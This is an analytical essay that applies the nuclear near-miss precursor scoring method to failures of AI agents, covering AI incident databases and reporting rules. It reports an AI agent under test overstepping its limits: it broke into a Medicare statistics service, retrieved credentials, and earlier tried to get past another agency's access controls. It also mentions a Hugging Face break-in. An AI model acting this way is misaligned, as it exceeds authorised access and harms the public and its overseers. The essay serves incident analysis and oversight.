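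Counting near misses isn't enough, because a wrong number that only the approver catches is much closer to a lost payment than one that the checking model catches. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for quantifying that difference.

### How the NRC scores a near miss

The method grew out of the argument over the Reactor Safety Study. In 1978 Harold Lewis's review group recommended that the NRC apply the study's methods to partial accidents as they happened. After Three Mile Island, an official inquiry called for a systematic review of operating experience across the industry, and the NRC set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme. The programme is still running, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in June.

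A precursor is an event that went part of the way towards damaging a reactor's core. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the procedure, roughly as follows:

1. Plants must report certain events to the NRC. A national laboratory screens the reports and sets aside about 85 per cent of them.
2. For an event that needs detailed study, an analyst takes a risk model of that particular plant, made of event trees and fault trees, and changes it to match what happened. Anything that failed in reality counts as failed.
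3. The model gives the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired something in time.
4. A second analyst checks the work. If the event is a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

If the event began with a disruption such as a sudden reactor shutdown or a loss of outside power, the result is the chance of core damage given that event. If instead a safety component was out of order for a while, the result is the increase in the chance of core damage over that period. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million. The NRC calls a precursor "important" at 1 in 10,000 or higher and "significant" at 1 in 1,000 or higher.

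The invoice company could do the same calculation. Suppose the reading model misreads a number and the checking model catches it. The misreading counts as certain because it happened. For a safeguard that worked, the calculation still uses its failure rate, since it might not work next time. The checking model passes 5 in 100 such numbers and the approver accepts 40 in 100 of those, so the score is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 in 100. If the number gets past both models and the approver stops it, the score is 40 in 100. The second episode is therefore 20 times as serious, although neither cost the company anything.

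The NRC's list of significant precursors contains many combined failures:

| Date | Plant | What happened | Chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1975 | Browns Ferry 1 | An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire, which cut power to safety systems | 4 in 10 |
| March 1978 | Rancho Seco | A failed power supply for instruments stopped the normal water supply, and false readings made operators slow to turn on the backup | 3 in 10 |
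| May 1985 | Hatch 1 | Water dripped onto a control panel, which led to a stuck-open valve and disabled a cooling system; another was out for maintenance | 2 in 1,000 |
| February 2002 | Davis-Besse | Inspectors found a damaged reactor lid, a drain that might clog and pumps that might fail | 6 in 1,000 |

### Faults that overlap

Some combined failures are found only when someone compares dates. In one of the NRC's examples, a backup generator fails its monthly test, and engineers conclude that it could not have worked at any time since the previous test. The plant's other generator was out for maintenance for five days of that month, so the plant had no working backup generator on those days.

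Some invented figures show why the five days matter. Suppose outside power fails in 1 month in 500, a working generator fails to start 1 time in 100, and the core is damaged if the plant loses outside power and both generators. With one generator broken for the month, the chance of damage is 1 in 500 × 1 in 100, or 1 in 50,000. During the five days with no generator, a power failure would be enough by itself. The chance of one in those five days is about 1 in 3,000, which is 20 times the risk from the other 25 days put together. (Real plants have further protection, so their scores would be lower.)

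The NRC has another programme that rates plant owners' shortcomings, usually one at a time. It can therefore miss an overlap between unrelated faults, just as the invoice company's three spreadsheet rows miss the combined failure. The precursor programme considers all known faults present at the time together, whatever their cause.

Precursor scoring still has gaps. Analysts look back through a plant's reports for no more than a year. Plants typically don't report when one of several interchangeable parts in a system fails, so analysts have to learn of these failures from inspectors or other records. A precursor score, like any fault tree, also covers only the pathways in the model, and most of the plant models leave out fires and floods inside the building. Analysts have to judge those risks separately.

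### Davis-Besse, 1977

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio reduced the water supply to a steam generator. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open. The NRC's record gives the cause as a missing relay in the valve's control circuit.

Cooling water was now escaping, but the water level in the tank that controls the reactor's pressure was rising. The operators apparently relied on that level and wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, the crew stopped the leak by closing a second valve behind it. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and there were no serious consequences.

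Several people saw what might have happened. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made the reactor, wrote that if it had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this kind of mistake. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, analysed the misleading water level and sent the results to both the manufacturer and the NRC. Nobody passed the warnings on to the companies running the other reactors.

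On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, much as the invoice company's green tick shows only that the checking model has finished. The operators thought the valve was shut, and when they saw the water level rising, they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The leak continued for more than two hours. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not reduced the cooling.

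Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor during the Davis-Besse incident, later wrote in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that it began almost identically to the Three Mile Island accident. Judged by components, links and harm, Davis-Besse was a near miss on the same pathway. The industry had this evidence 18 months before Three Mile Island but failed to circulate it.

### What an AI version would need

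The invoice company could already score its near misses, because it has measured how often each safeguard fails on the errors that reach it. Few other users of AI agents are likely to have such figures. Nobody has anything like the NRC's plant models for a general-purpose agent, and a new version of the agent could make such a model obsolete within weeks.

A rougher score would still be useful. An analyst could record how many safeguards remained when the episode stopped, and whether they shared a base model, a data source or a tired reviewer. Analysts would look first at episodes that stopped only at the last safeguard. Each incident report would have to include the model versions, their permissions, the order of events and which safeguards acted. It would also need the number of runs, because ten near misses in a thousand runs are much more worrying than ten in a billion.

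Somebody outside the company would also have to read the reports. Each invoice company might see one odd episode with the confusing typeface and think little of it, but a body that received reports from 50 companies would notice the pattern. That body would also need the authority to warn the other companies, or at least a habit of doing so. Warning others was the step that failed after Davis-Besse.

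### What incident databases record

The existing public records of AI failures serve a different purpose, which is to show readers what kind of thing happened and where to read more. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems reportedly caused or nearly caused harm. Its page on *OpenAI models* lists each incident with a date, a short summary and a count of reports. One 2024 entry, with two reports, concerns the alleged use of stolen credentials to run AI services at other people's expense.

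The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a similar monitor. The OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) includes an AI-written summary and an explanation of how the monitor classified the event. According to the explanation, the outage did not cause harm as the OECD defines it. The summary does not give the cause of the outage, so an analyst couldn't tell from it whether one component failed or four.

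These collections are useful for showing that a type of harm has occurred and for finding cases to investigate, though the number of reports measures public interest rather than how often the harm occurs. They are less useful for finding combined failures. A summary based on press coverage can't contain more technical detail than the journalists had, and journalists often settle on one cause. If the invoice company lost a large payment, the entry might read "AI system pays fraudster" and leave out the skipped lookup and the approver, so anyone searching for cases where two models and a reviewer failed together would not find it.

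Near misses and failures inside companies are even less likely to appear in the public record. If the approver stopped a payment, journalists would probably never hear about it. The incident at Services Australia, described below, happened in June 2026, but OpenAI first told the Australian government about it in September, so a search of the public record in July would have missed it.

### New definitions and reporting duties

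In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The guidance covers incidents that occur while companies train or test highly capable AI agents, and it uses the same "SI" label for such systems as NIST's draft catalogue of attacks.

An "SI control incident" is an event in which one or more agents take significant actions that nobody instructed, and those actions compromise an operator's limits on the task or the means of human oversight. Actions that follow an attacker's hidden instructions count as instructed, so they are excluded. An event can qualify without affecting anyone outside the company, so some of these incidents would be near misses under the definition used for the invoice company, where an incident requires harm.

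An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. This is a valuable addition because it gives companies a reason to record episodes that ended well. However, somebody has to decide what was foreseeable, and a company that has never written down a pathway to an incident may not recognise its early steps.

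Under these definitions, the invoice company's three-part failure would be neither, because misreading a digit is a mistake in an authorised task and no agent has gone beyond its limits. If the assistant edited the supplier records without permission to get a payment through, that could be a control incident. A footnote gives two examples: unauthorised financial transactions, and agents exploiting a weakness that human error had introduced. The second example is a combined failure, and official guidance describes it as one.

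The ten practices are voluntary and run from preparation to reporting. The last three cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. The agencies advise companies to score the severity of incidents and near misses, but list severity scores as an area for future work, so two companies could score the same episode differently.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover several recent episodes involving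 OpenAI's agents. OpenAI was then preparing a voluntary framework for reporting such episodes, but Johnston thought this would not be enough.

### The Services Australia incident

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

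*OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of the incident. The company expected the model to use published statistics, but the model had trouble finding the figures. It gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics service and searched internal files for the answer. OpenAI found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the effect on personal privacy minor.

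Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline from documents released in parliament:

- **19 June.** The agent tries and fails to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turns to the Medicare service and gets in.
- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally, after a review covering "billions" of past runs.
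- **10 September.** OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff see the message almost 36 hours later.
- **15 September.** Services Australia confirms that the weakness is real.

It took nine days from the email for the news to reach the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator.

This was a combined failure. The agent went beyond its task, the test set-up let it reach live government websites, the Medicare service had a weakness, and OpenAI did not notice for nearly eight weeks. Blocking the connection or securing the service would have kept the agent out. Earlier detection could have limited what followed.

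The failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare was also a precursor, from the same run and the same morning as the breach. A monitor that treated it as a near miss and stopped the agent could have prevented the breach, though this is easy to propose in hindsight. Stopping every run after any blocked request would interrupt a lot of harmless work, but an attempt to get past an access control is a much narrower trigger.

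OpenAI said in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but in a statement later that month it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Anyone compiling an incident database from the email would have recorded a less serious incident than the one OpenAI later described.

### A response built for attackers

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* with five other government bodies. The review found that the government's incident processes were well designed and tested for malicious activity, but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". It also found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate.

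Officials were unsure whether the incident was new, and how new, so they did not consider its wider implications early on. How specifically they described it also affected who was told. Described only as a website weakness, the case was a matter for the agency's security team, but ministers also needed to know that an AI agent had broken into a government service with no attacker behind it.

A response plan can avoid this without naming every pathway. It could require staff to escalate any case that fits none of the usual categories and classify it later. The review recommended faster information sharing between technical agencies and the national coordinator, which would help with many kinds of incidents.

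### What the guidance had described beforehand

PM&C wrote that incidents of this nature "were warnings months ago and are a reality now". That fairly describes the general danger. Reid and colleagues recount that the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 had found failures by agents distinctive because people have fewer chances to step in. The EU's code of practice already named both loss of control and cyberattacks as risks that developers should model. Risk lists already commonly included excessive permissions and weak monitoring.

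None of the frameworks compared earlier describes the whole sequence, in which a model under internal test gets a harmless research question, breaks into a government website to answer it, and goes unnoticed for weeks. Some excluded it by design. The report by Reid and colleagues, dated 10 August 2026, covers failures that arise between two or more agents and treats the failures of a single agent as background. NIST's draft catalogue of attacks applies only to cases with an attacker, and there was no attacker in this one.

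The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes very close to describing the sequence. It covers agents in training and evaluation, recommends restricting their network access to an approved list where possible, and advises companies to expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses. But it appeared four months after the event, and earlier practical advice on this combination was less specific.

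The earlier lists showed that such an incident was possible, but not when or where to expect it. A developer that looked for possible combinations of failures in its own test set-up could have made a more specific prediction, because it knew which models had live internet access and which safeguards it had removed.

### What changed once it was real

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it had added network restrictions and monitoring to its research systems. The company could have adopted these ordinary precautions while the pathway was still hypothetical, because they did not depend on knowing which website an agent might enter.

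The Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. They include considering mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and looking for ways to encourage reports of near misses, such as protecting companies that disclose them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government also plans a new regulator and legislation in 2027. Officials will consider making it an offence for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

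Protection for disclosures can conflict with tougher penalties. The threat of prosecution gives a company more reason to prevent incidents, but it also gives the company a reason not to look through its old logs. Aviation and nuclear regulators have had to manage the same conflict. A workable compromise might protect prompt reports of near misses while punishing concealment.

The incident is strong evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but it is little help in estimating how often. If OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, even a one-in-a-billion failure would have occurred several times. The review may also have missed some cases, so the known ones set only a lower limit. PM&C expects more incidents, and points to comparable cases that OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed outside Australia. In one, OpenAI reported that an outside tester's environment was connected to the internet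 when it should have been cut off, because somebody had configured it wrongly.

### The warnings that did not come true

After an accident, hindsight bias makes the warning that matched it look obvious. Warnings that matched no accident are harder to remember, but nobody can judge how good the successful warning was without them. The NRC's list allows a rough check on this bias.

The list contains 15 significant precursors from 1977 and 1978, the two years before Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse event of September 1977 scored 1 in 1,000, the lowest score that qualifies. Eleven of the 15 scored higher, and Rancho Seco scored 300 times as high. An official with that list in early 1979 would have had little reason to put Davis-Besse at the top. (Nobody had such a list, because the programme began after the accident.)

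None of the 15 events damaged a core. If the scores were right and the events were unrelated, the chance of that result was about 64 per cent, so most of these alarming events could be expected to end without core damage.

Hindsight doesn't fully excuse the response to Davis-Besse, however. The score covers one episode at one plant and leaves out the chance that the same valve would stick at another plant with a similar reactor. Engineers had also identified the mistake operators were likely to make, and sending clear instructions to the other plants would have cost very little.

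The same check for AI would need a dated list of the pathways people had described before June 2026, including those that have not occurred. Reid and colleagues' stories about a factory, a power grid and a team of fraud detectors are more detailed than the earlier warnings about agents breaking into websites, but they are invented. If experts had published five equally specific pathways and one came true within a year, their next list would deserve close attention, but one success out of 5,000 would mean very little.

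Someone could start such a list now. Each entry would name the components, the links and the harm, as in the rule for deciding whether a failure has happened before, and give a date for checking. Hochstein's forecast of AI agents that make a software outage worse would be a good candidate. The person checking should mark an entry "not recorded" instead of "has not happened". In July 2026, OpenAI described another break-in by its models, at the AI company Hugging Face, as "unprecedented". The Medicare breach was already in OpenAI's logs, but the company did not yet know about it and so could not compare the two. The July case may well have been more sophisticated.
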